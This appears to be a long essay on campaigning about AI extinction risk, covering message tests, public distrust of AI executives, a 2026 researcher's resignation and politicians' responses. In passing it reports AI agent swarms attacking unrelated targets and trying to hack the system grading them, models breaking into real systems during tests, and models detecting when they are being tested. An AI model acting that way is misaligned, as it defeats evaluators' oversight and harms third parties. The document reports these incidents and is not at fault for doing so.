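Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners should mostly stop using warnings of extinction to mobilise the public. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages of similar length on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages from the 18, and the person chose which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas in an ordinary survey they can rate every message highly.

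Of the six themes, jobs was the most persuasive on average. Messages about children also did very well, and the three of them scored more evenly than the messages on any other theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, and world events may have raised their score. People more often chose inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Direct statements of a risk to jobs or children worked better than appeals to expert agreement, claims that other people were worried, or short, vivid stories.

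This is the most direct comparison of themes available, but it tested only three messages about extinction, a small sample of what a campaigner could say. With so few, one message can greatly affect a theme's score. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of a message about AI being a good therapist until it made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, its average was zero, meaning that people chose the other two as best and worst about equally often. A better message might also have raised extinction's score.

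The method also ranks messages without showing how well any of them works. Extinction messages would come last if they were the weakest of the 18, whether the full set moved people strongly or hardly at all. People were also predicting their own behaviour, since nobody gave them a real petition to sign.

Averages can also hide a small group that cares intensely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message about jobs persuades 20% of people to sign a petition, while a message about extinction persuades 1% to spend every weekend campaigning. The jobs message would easily win a test like this one, but a new movement might need the 1% more than the 20%. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that talk of mortal danger moved the existing AI safety community to act, though they consider those people unusual.

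In their focus groups, however, participants cared a lot about work but rarely connected the threat to their own jobs with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A person might therefore choose the jobs message in a survey but then sign up for a course instead of writing to a politician. Children may be the better campaign theme, since participants kept returning to the suicides of teenagers who had talked to chatbots, and concern about children crosses party lines.

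A 1965 experiment in the fear-appeal collection is consistent with this, though it is far too small to rely on. Powell frightened groups of men with threats to themselves, their families or the nation. The threat to the family moved attitudes by 0.84 standard deviations in the recommended direction, and the threat to the nation moved them by 0.01. Each of these comparisons involved fewer than 30 people.

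### Concern in five countries

Trippenbach and colleagues also draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. But when asked about particular effects, 60% were concerned about AI disrupting relationships and 57% about jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might develop a romantic relationship with an AI.

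The paper also reports that about 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI, a figure that has held steady across several polls and is about the same as those for relationships and jobs. So extinction's poor score in the message test probably doesn't mean that people dismiss the danger. They may worry about it and still find it a weak reason to sign something today, perhaps because they can't see what their signature would achieve.

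The researchers used the survey to look for people who would be easier to mobilise. They asked respondents where they stood between 15 pairs of opposing statements, combined answers that tended to go together, and used a computer to sort respondents into 20 groups with similar views. They then picked out five groups that were concerned about AI and more likely to take political action, and focused on two of them.

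The first group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", are educated, politically active people who use AI a lot and fear for their own jobs. The second, the "World Guardians", are somewhat older and better off, and worry more about society and future generations than about their own work. The researchers estimate that there are 20.2 million Tech-Positive Urbanites and 31.2 million World Guardians in the five countries.

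This is a sensible way to choose an audience for a first campaign, but it doesn't show that the campaign would succeed. When researchers pick the most promising of 20 groups, some will look promising partly by chance, so a second survey would probably find smaller differences. The groups are also based on what people said about themselves before anyone had tried to mobilise them.

The researchers who wrote the paper are also campaigners. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which ran the survey and wants the public to take more interest in AI's risks, and one works for the campaign agency Blue State. They had already argued, on psychological grounds, against leading with extinction, so the result suits their case. But they also want governments to prevent an AI catastrophe, and they had no obvious reason to make that subject look unpopular. Someone with a different view of strategy should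 repeat the test with new messages and a real request.

### Would laws about everyday harms reduce the risk of extinction?

Campaigns about jobs or children could succeed without reducing the danger of superhuman AI. Governments might pay for retraining, extend unemployment benefits or tax companies that replace workers. Concern about children could lead to age limits and parental controls for chatbots. None of these measures would stop a company from building a more capable system and losing control of it before releasing it to the public.

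Trippenbach and colleagues recognise this problem and hope that officials could later use powers created to address one harm against much larger dangers. For example, a lawmaker who wants to prevent suicides linked to chatbots might require companies to test systems before release, submit to independent audits, accept legal liability and protect employees who report problems. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy security eventually merged into one agenda.

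The government's inspection powers would carry over more easily than its tests. An auditor who checks whether a chatbot responds safely to a distressed teenager learns almost nothing about whether it could break into another company's computers. But the government would already have auditors, a legal right to inspect and companies used to cooperating, and adding a second test is easier than creating an inspectorate. Liability for harm would help less with extinction because there would be no survivors to bring a claim.

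The paper's evidence that everyday harms raise demand for regulation comes partly from Google searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the CAIS statement and the first AI safety summit, then rose in August 2025 when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. The timing suggests a link, but searches follow the news and can fall just as quickly. People may also search for regulation without asking lawmakers to pass any.

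Campaigners who talk about jobs in public while mainly fearing extinction could also face Soares's objection that this looks "fishy". They don't have to hide their fear of extinction, since Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that hearing about it makes people care less about present harms. Campaigners could begin with a chatbot that harmed a child, say that companies don't fully control what they build, and explain why that becomes more dangerous as the systems become more capable. Trippenbach and colleagues say that campaigners must make this connection deliberately if they want the spillover to happen. To make it, they will eventually have to mention extinction and decide how bluntly to put it.

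## Does it matter who gives the warning?

Most listeners cannot check the argument about misaligned goals themselves, so they have to decide how much to trust the person making it. Many of the best-known warnings come from people who run or work for AI companies. They know the technology well but may also profit from what they say about it.

### Competence and honesty

A speaker's credibility depends on whether listeners believe the speaker knows the subject and is saying what they really think. When a mechanic tells you that your car needs new brakes, their long experience is a good reason to trust the diagnosis, but an experienced mechanic can still mislead you to make a sale.

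The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asks Americans about scientists' competence and trustworthiness, and whether scientists share their values. Slashdot's *Survey Finds Public Perception of Scientists' Credibility Has Slipped* gives these results from 2024:

| Share who agree that they... | AI scientists | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|
| are competent | 49% | 62% |
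| are trustworthy | 28% | 54% |
| share my values | 15% | 38% |

Trust in AI scientists is 21 points lower than their perceived competence, compared with a gap of only 8 points for climate scientists. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, which uses panel data from 2023 to 2025, found that AI scientists again had the worst overall ratings, mainly because people thought their work was causing unintended consequences.

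Those surveys were about scientists. Pollsters rarely ask whether AI executives are competent, perhaps because most people assume they are, but they often ask whether people trust them. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. In March, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, 5% told Quinnipiac that organisations representing their interests were driving the development of AI. Distrust was already high in 2023, when 82% of voters in a survey listed in the campaign group Public Citizen's poll tracker did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves.

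Warning people about AI doesn't seem to make an executive much more trusted. In August 2026, CNBC and the pollster Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 about nine industry figures. About 75% distrusted Amodei, who often warns about AI, according to unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026). The same share distrusted Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, and about 70% distrusted Altman. Alex Karp of the software company Palantir was the most distrusted, at 81%, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella the least, at 65%. Some respondents may have barely known the people they were judging.

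None of these polls asked whether people believed the executives' warnings. People can distrust a company because they believe its warnings and see it carrying on anyway. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% were both concerned and distrustful (74 + 73 − 100). That month, 73% also told Reuters and Ipsos they worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll · May 2026* (2026) describes a similar reaction to Musk, whose warnings made an impression on many respondents even though a majority didn't trust him to manage the risk.

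### Is it marketing?

People who doubt the executives' honesty usually argue that talk of extinction might be good for business. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued this in the online magazine Undark after the CAIS statement of May 2023. "Doomsaying is great marketing," he wrote, because a technology that could end humanity must be very powerful, and businesses that don't buy it will fear being left behind. He also thought companies could deal with a distant threat more cheaply than with present harms. They can respond to a distant threat with white papers, workshops and donations to computer science departments, whereas reducing bias or energy use takes staff and money.

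Calo knew many of the signatories and thought most of them were sincere. By contrast, James O'Sullivan calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay for *Noema*. He argues that executives present themselves as reluctant guardians who must build the dangerous machine before somebody less responsible does, which helps them justify enormous valuations, light regulation and keeping decisions in their own hands.

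In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complains that journalists assume the people making the technology must know best, and he quotes the linguist Emily Bender on "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". On this view, the public should question the industry's competence as well as its honesty, because knowing how to train a language model doesn't make someone an authority on the future of humanity.

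Rivals have made the charge too. In April 2026, Anthropic unveiled a model it considered too powerful for general release, and Amodei repeated his warning of a "serious employment crisis". Altman called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). Altman had given bleak warnings of his own. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) points out that such talk frightens consumers but suits investors, because it implies that only a few companies can build AI safely.

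One reply to the charge that AI companies' warnings are advertising is that carmakers don't advertise by saying their cars may kill everyone on the road. Such warnings also encourage voters to demand regulation. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development.

However, regulation can help a large company if it hurts smaller rivals more. For example, if safety tests cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion could easily afford them, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would have to close. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. When the AI employees published their letter in July 2026, critics accused them of seeking regulatory capture and asked why the companies didn't simply stop by themselves, according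 to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

Self-interest is a weaker explanation for a company's warning when the company also asks for binding limits that would hurt it as much as its competitors. Calo found it telling that Altman signed the CAIS statement but threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe if regulation there became too burdensome.

People with no AI company to promote also give the warning. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. In Field's survey of AI specialists, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though this is a much weaker claim than predicting extinction. O'Sullivan replies that academics are less independent than they look. Universities want the industry's money, and wealthy donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, have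 paid for much of the research on AI risk. Such funding could explain why a young researcher picks the subject, but it doesn't explain well why Hinton gave up his job.

An academic who signs a public warning may not share its main concern. *Why They're Worried* (2023), based on interviews with experts who had signed that year's letter calling for a pause, found that only a few shared the letter's focus on existential risk. Many cared far more about problems AI was already causing.

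The strongest evidence that companies didn't invent the danger to sell AI is that people described it long before there were chatbots to sell. O'Sullivan himself traces the idea to the mathematicians John von Neumann and Irving John Good in the 1950s and 1960s. A company can still exploit an old idea, and its executives can benefit from a warning they sincerely believe.

### A resignation in September 2026

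On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model acquires its basic abilities, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes his main accusation, that the two companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

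Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt" (Nairametrics, 2026). He said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in public to sound reasonable, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. (Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* has a fuller version of the thread in Croatian.) He thought Anthropic understood the stakes but was trapped in a race because it believed nobody else would act responsibly.

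He had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for caution, and he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He did not accuse it of faking its safety work, but he expected it to compromise, because "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He thought American companies could now agree to slow down together, but that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

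The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him. "Jacob is correct here," Hubinger wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026).

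Hubinger's figure supports Coxon's claim less closely than it seems to, because Coxon was talking about the end of the decade, a little over four years away, and Hubinger was talking about the next ten years. But Coxon's claim was mostly about what AI researchers believe, and Hubinger was in a good position to confirm that.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over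 the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

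He said that pacing did not mean halting the training of models. He hadn't supported a pause in 2023, he said, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Amodei's essay did not mention Coxon, but Amodei said separately that he agreed with him "much more than I disagree", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei shared Coxon's diagnosis. The main difference it identifies is that the only step Anthropic promised to take on its own was to let outsiders watch, with any actual slowdown depending on other companies and governments.

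Altman had accused Amodei of marketing through fear, but five months later he supported the call and promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

Anthropic was also preparing to go public, at a valuation that Infobae, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, puts at $2 trillion. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports the cynical reading that the essay was a ploy ahead of the share sale. He also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI, both American, dominated frontier AI by then, so an agreement to slow everyone down would have suited them fairly well.

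Anthropic later made a greater sacrifice by postponing the training of a model, as Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay was at least six weeks, according to Amodei. This partly answers the complaint that he would slow down only if everyone else did, although six weeks is a short time.

### Why a familiar claim spread so far

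Hardly anything in Coxon's posts was new. Hinton, Yudkowsky and the CAIS signatories had been saying similar things for years, and more than 1,000 AI employees had signed a milder warning in July. Yet by 13 September Coxon's announcement had 169 million views, according to paddo, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024. (X counts how often it displays a post, so far fewer than 169 million people will have read it.)

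Commentators have offered several explanations for the attention Coxon's post received, all of them conjecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* stresses that he left the company with the best reputation for safety, two months before he would have received his shares. The shares can't account for most of the attention, because the post already had more than 115 million views when Axios revealed that detail on 9 September. That was about two-thirds of the total it had reached four days later.

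Resigning over safety isn't enough to explain the difference either, since Leike had also done so and was far more senior. But Leike did not say that everyone might die, so the message could explain part of it.

The timing may also have made "superhuman systems" easier to believe in for people who had just read the news. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Two days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for a coordinated slowdown. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* describes both events. In the same week, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its models breaking into real systems during tests.

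Ball suggests that the posts were perhaps a final straw for people already uneasy about how AI was changing their lives. He also thinks the industry has groomed the public for years to react with awe. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

The billionaire Bill Ackman and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang were among the famous users who helped to spread the posts, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026). Their help may explain how the announcement reached so many people, but not why it appealed to Ackman and Yang.

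The recent incidents seem the most likely explanation, because they are the clearest difference between 2024 and 2026, and message tests from that summer support it. But whether a post goes viral also depends a good deal on luck, and one case isn't enough to separate these causes.

### How much should a listener update?

Economists call an action a costly signal if someone who is pretending would lose much more by it than someone who is sincere. Talk is usually a weak signal because anyone can do it. Leaving a good job to warn people is stronger evidence of sincerity, since someone who didn't believe the warning would have little reason to leave.

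Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of 1,000 AI chief executives believe the danger is serious. Of those, 300 warn the public, and so do 200 of the executives who don't believe it, because warning impresses investors. Since 300 of the 500 executives who warn the public believe the danger is serious, a listener who hears a warning can be 60% confident that the speaker believes it.

Suppose half of 1,000 employees believe the danger is serious. Of those 500 believers, 20 resign to warn people. Only one of the other 500 does the same, perhaps to become famous. A listener can then be about 95% confident (20 out of 21) that someone who resigns to give a warning is sincere.

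The listener also needs to know how often insiders are right. Suppose the listener starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the danger is serious, and that 90% of insiders would believe in the danger if it were serious and 40% would if it weren't. On these figures, half of all insiders believe in it, as above. The chance that the danger is serious is then 36% if an insider believes in it and 4% if an insider doesn't.

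| What the listener learns | Chance that the speaker believes it | Chance that the danger is serious |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% |
| A chief executive warns | 60% | 23% |
| An employee resigns to warn | 95% | 34% |
| The speaker is certainly sincere | 100% | 36% |

In this example, the resignation should raise the listener's estimate by 14 percentage points and the chief executive's speech should raise it by three. Even perfect proof that the speaker was sincere would raise it only to 36%, because insiders so often believe in the danger when it isn't there. If only 10% of insiders made that mistake, the same proof would raise the estimate to 69%.

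The main disagreement is about how easily insiders could convince one another of a danger that doesn't exist. They can examine unreleased models that outsiders can't, which should help them judge the danger correctly. But people who already fear AI may be more likely to apply to a company known for worrying about it, and once there they mostly talk to colleagues who share the fear. Ten resignations from one company are therefore weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

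Coxon's warning was a costly signal, but an imperfect one. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he didn't yet own the shares he lost. He kept his OpenAI shares and became famous. But he also said he was leaving the industry, and a slowdown would presumably reduce the value of those shares. Hubinger stayed in his job, but his admission that his employer has no plan for superintelligence is also hard to explain as advertising.

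People can make large sacrifices for beliefs that turn out to be false. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they sincerely expected the world to end that October. Coxon had much better access to evidence than they did, but his resignation still shows only what he believed.

Coxon told Axios that models detecting when researchers are testing them was once science fiction and is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He observed this at work, so his competence and honesty are good reasons to accept it. His forecast of human extinction is an inference, and it depends on the same disputed argument about goals and control as everyone else's. A listener has to judge that argument separately.

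### Experiments on the messenger

Researchers can test whether the speaker matters by attributing the same message to different people. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) did this with 2,142 Americans. Some read a message from either a scientist or a journalist that AI saves energy, and others read one that it wastes energy, also from either a scientist or a journalist. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

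| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the message mattered a great deal, but its source made almost no difference. Of the many outcomes the researchers measured, only the preference for an AI-enabled fridge depended on who was speaking, and with so many outcomes, one result like that could easily be due to chance. They also cite a 2019 experiment on home heating in which four kinds of messenger, differing in knowledge and trustworthiness, were equally effective.

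The source of an extinction warning may still matter. The experiment hardly tested suspicion of motives, because neither the scientist nor the journalist stood to make money from what they said about AI and energy. A claim about electricity use is also easier to believe than a claim that everyone may die, and listeners may care more about who is speaking when the claim is extraordinary.

In the July focus groups described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), testers cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the testers replaced the executives' warnings with the Hugging Face break-in, which was new to most participants and worked better. They never tried another speaker, such as a retired general or an independent scientist,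 so conservatives may have distrusted these three men in particular or appeals to authority in general.

A better experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could show everyone the same short warning and randomly attribute it to a chief executive, a professor with no ties to the industry, an employee who had just resigned, or nobody. They could then ask people separately how competent and how honest the speaker seemed, and how likely they thought extinction was. If the employee scored higher on honesty but estimates of the risk were the same across the versions, Coxon's sacrifice would be a poor explanation for the effect of his posts. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

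## How have politicians responded?

Since 2023, politicians' responses to warnings about superhuman AI have ranged from laughter to a bill that would ban it. The reasons they give for not acting have changed more than the warnings themselves.

### A joke and a misunderstanding

On 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the open letter calling for a pause. According to the transcript at the American Presidency Project, he said that a thousand of the world's smartest people saw "profound risks to society and humanity" and wanted regulation. Jean-Pierre answered soberly, pointing to principles the administration had published the previous October and to a "comprehensive process" under way.

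Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre. Doocy asked, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre mentioned the comprehensive process again and later thanked him for the drama. The next reporter apologised for raising "a little more serious topic", an American detained in Russia.

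This is a poor test of how much wording matters. Doocy was trying to be funny the second time, and Jean-Pierre remarked on his delivery, so people may have been laughing at him rather than at the claim. Both questions also got the same policy answer despite the different wording.

Journalists then made the story sound more like a film. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* described questions about a "robot apocalypse", although Doocy had not mentioned robots. The AI researcher David Krueger took the question seriously, replying in *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?* (2023) that the worry was, unfortunately, not crazy, and asking why more experts weren't speaking up.

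Nobody laughed at the warning about superhuman AI at the Senate hearing on 16 May, but the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, still missed its point. He read out a line in which Sam Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, "which is really my biggest nightmare in the long term".

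Altman didn't correct him. He talked about employment at some length and described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Another witness, the scientist Gary Marcus, then said that he didn't think Altman's worst fear was employment, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Altman replied that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He still didn't mention extinction, though two weeks later he signed the CAIS statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

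Blumenthal's guess that "existence of humanity" referred to unemployment replaced an unfamiliar danger with one that senators deal with all the time. A senator who believes this will look for retraining schemes. A campaigner might still welcome the change of subject, because jobs were the most persuasive theme in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues. Altman's evasive answers were at least as much to blame for the misunderstanding as Blumenthal's guess, and they fit Coxon's later complaint that executives choose their words to sound reasonable.

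### Sunak's reassurance

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, told an audience at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023 that humanity could lose control of AI completely in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He read out the CAIS statement in full, then said that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now" and that some experts thought it would never happen.

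Sunak accepted that extinction was possible and that governments should act, but he called the risk unlikely and not yet urgent. He argued that leaders had to take it seriously because AI developers were warning about it, and that companies shouldn't be "marking their own homework". He had put £100 million into a taskforce, and he announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. He chose not to rush to regulate, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand.

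Sunak mentioned extinction in the speech, but he also promised the public "peace of mind" three times, and again a week later in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*. Some listeners still heard mainly the alarming part. The Spectator Australia's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023) suggested "Dr Doom" as a nickname. Others thought he was focusing on the wrong dangers, and Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* quoted experts who wanted more attention to harms that AI was already causing.

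The reassurance may still have made the policy easier to carry out. If the prime minister had told people to worry, he would have had to explain why he was only testing models. But the reassurance also gave people little reason to demand stronger measures.

### What campaigners hear in private

Akash, who worked for the Center for AI Safety, had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in Washington in May and June 2023. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, he recalls wondering whether they would say, "ha! Extinction risks? That sounds like sci-fi". Most were open to the idea, and some even said they were worried about "SkyNet-like AIs", a reference to the *Terminator* films.

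The harder problem was that staffers who agreed with Akash didn't plan to do anything. Many were glad someone else was thinking about extinction, but they had a long list of other priorities and didn't expect their member of Congress to take it up. About 10% of the offices were considering AI legislation of their own or an important role in someone else's. Akash counted about four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction and were in a position to help. Several asked him for a draft bill, which he didn't have.

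Akash points out that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and would never have told him he was wasting their time. One commenter on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* claimed that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen. Introductions to colleagues and follow-up questions are therefore better evidence of interest than compliments. Akash had also usually included loss of control in a longer list of dangers, so the friendly reception is weaker evidence of how staff would react to a talk mainly about superintelligence. He later thought he should have stressed loss of control more.

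Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, Leticia García Martínez, policy adviser at the British group ControlAI, briefed more than 70 members of the British parliament and the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, stressing the risk of human extinction from AI. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that about one in three then publicly supported the group's campaign. People had told the group at the outset that lawmakers would never back such strong wording.

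García Martínez recommends citing other people's authority first. If a campaigner opens by saying that AI could cause extinction, the lawmaker asks how, and the campaigner has to defend the whole argument at once. García Martínez instead shows lawmakers the CAIS statement and lets them read the list of signatories before explaining the risk in short phrases they can repeat to constituents, such as "AI is grown, not built".

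The objections that García Martínez reports were mostly not about science fiction:

- Some lawmakers suspected that chief executives were exaggerating to attract investment.
- One thought that if a company built something too dangerous, its board would stop it.
- Some asked how anyone could control AI when governments couldn't even get videos of suicides taken off the internet.
- A staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!"

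The last remark is a reason to show people what newer systems can do. But someone who makes the complaint about suicide videos may fully accept the danger and have given up on governments. García Martínez replies that nobody can uninvent a technology once it is released, so the time to act is before then.

Both accounts come from campaigners describing their own work, and neither includes a comparison group. The campaigners didn't randomly choose which lawmakers would see the list of signatories first, so we can't tell whether showing it first works better than showing it later. They could easily test this in their next hundred meetings.

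### Counting supporters

By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster. The supporters were only about 9% of all parliamentarians. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, puts the share of lawmakers who signed after a meeting at about 48.5%, up from one in three earlier. A better pitch may explain the rise, but AI was also in the news more. Lawmakers who agree to a briefing are also probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email.

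ControlAI gathered signatures quickly compared with other British campaigns. It gained about 94 parliamentarians a year, while Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, gained about 45. The co-authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI and includes some of ControlAI's staff, a conflict of interest they disclose.

A lawmaker could sign ControlAI's statement without personally believing that extinction is a serious possibility. The statement says that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The signatories themselves say only that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and that Britain should regulate the most powerful systems. This cautious wording probably helped ControlAI recruit signatories, as similar caution did for the public letters.

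There is little survey evidence on how officials view the risk of extinction from AI. Signatures and polite conversations are poor substitutes because they leave out the officials who declined to meet. An anonymous survey of a random sample of legislators would show more clearly what they believe.

Ministers have also heard much more from industry. Lgonza's analysis counts 314 AI-related meetings with ministers at the British technology department between late 2024 and the end of 2025, with nearly nine industry participants for each one from outside industry. ControlAI attended none of them. Its supporters in Parliament are mostly backbenchers and members of the House of Lords, who can start debates but rarely change government policy on their own.

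They have at least moved on from signing statements. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed letting a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Sobel has also introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI drew up, though Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law. In July, Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, was leading a push for the government to recognise AI as a security threat, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

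British security officials use similar language. A House of Lords Library briefing quotes a speech from MI5, the domestic security service: "I am not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios." The speaker then said that AI might never "mean" us harm but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. This is roughly the argument about misaligned goals, which holds that AI could be dangerous without being malicious.

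### Alarm from opposite sides

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, went furthest. On 3 September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator wrote safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements. Its penalties would match those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*.

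*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence unusually broadly. It includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range" of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would use the term AGI for a system that only matches people. In November, *Reason* magazine argued that some existing models already meet the act's definition. The definition also covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which is much closer to what the warnings are about.

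The bill has not become law. *Reason* reported in November that Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would be easier to explain to someone who finds "superintelligence" hard to picture, because companies already use AI in their own research.

Bernie Sanders presents the danger as a matter of corporate power. A press release from his Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, promises to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that people can't control. In March he had proposed a halt to building data centres, and *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) gave experts' warnings of catastrophe as the first reason. His framing gives people who distrust technology companies, and who might dismiss those companies' warnings as marketing, a reason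 to support a ban.

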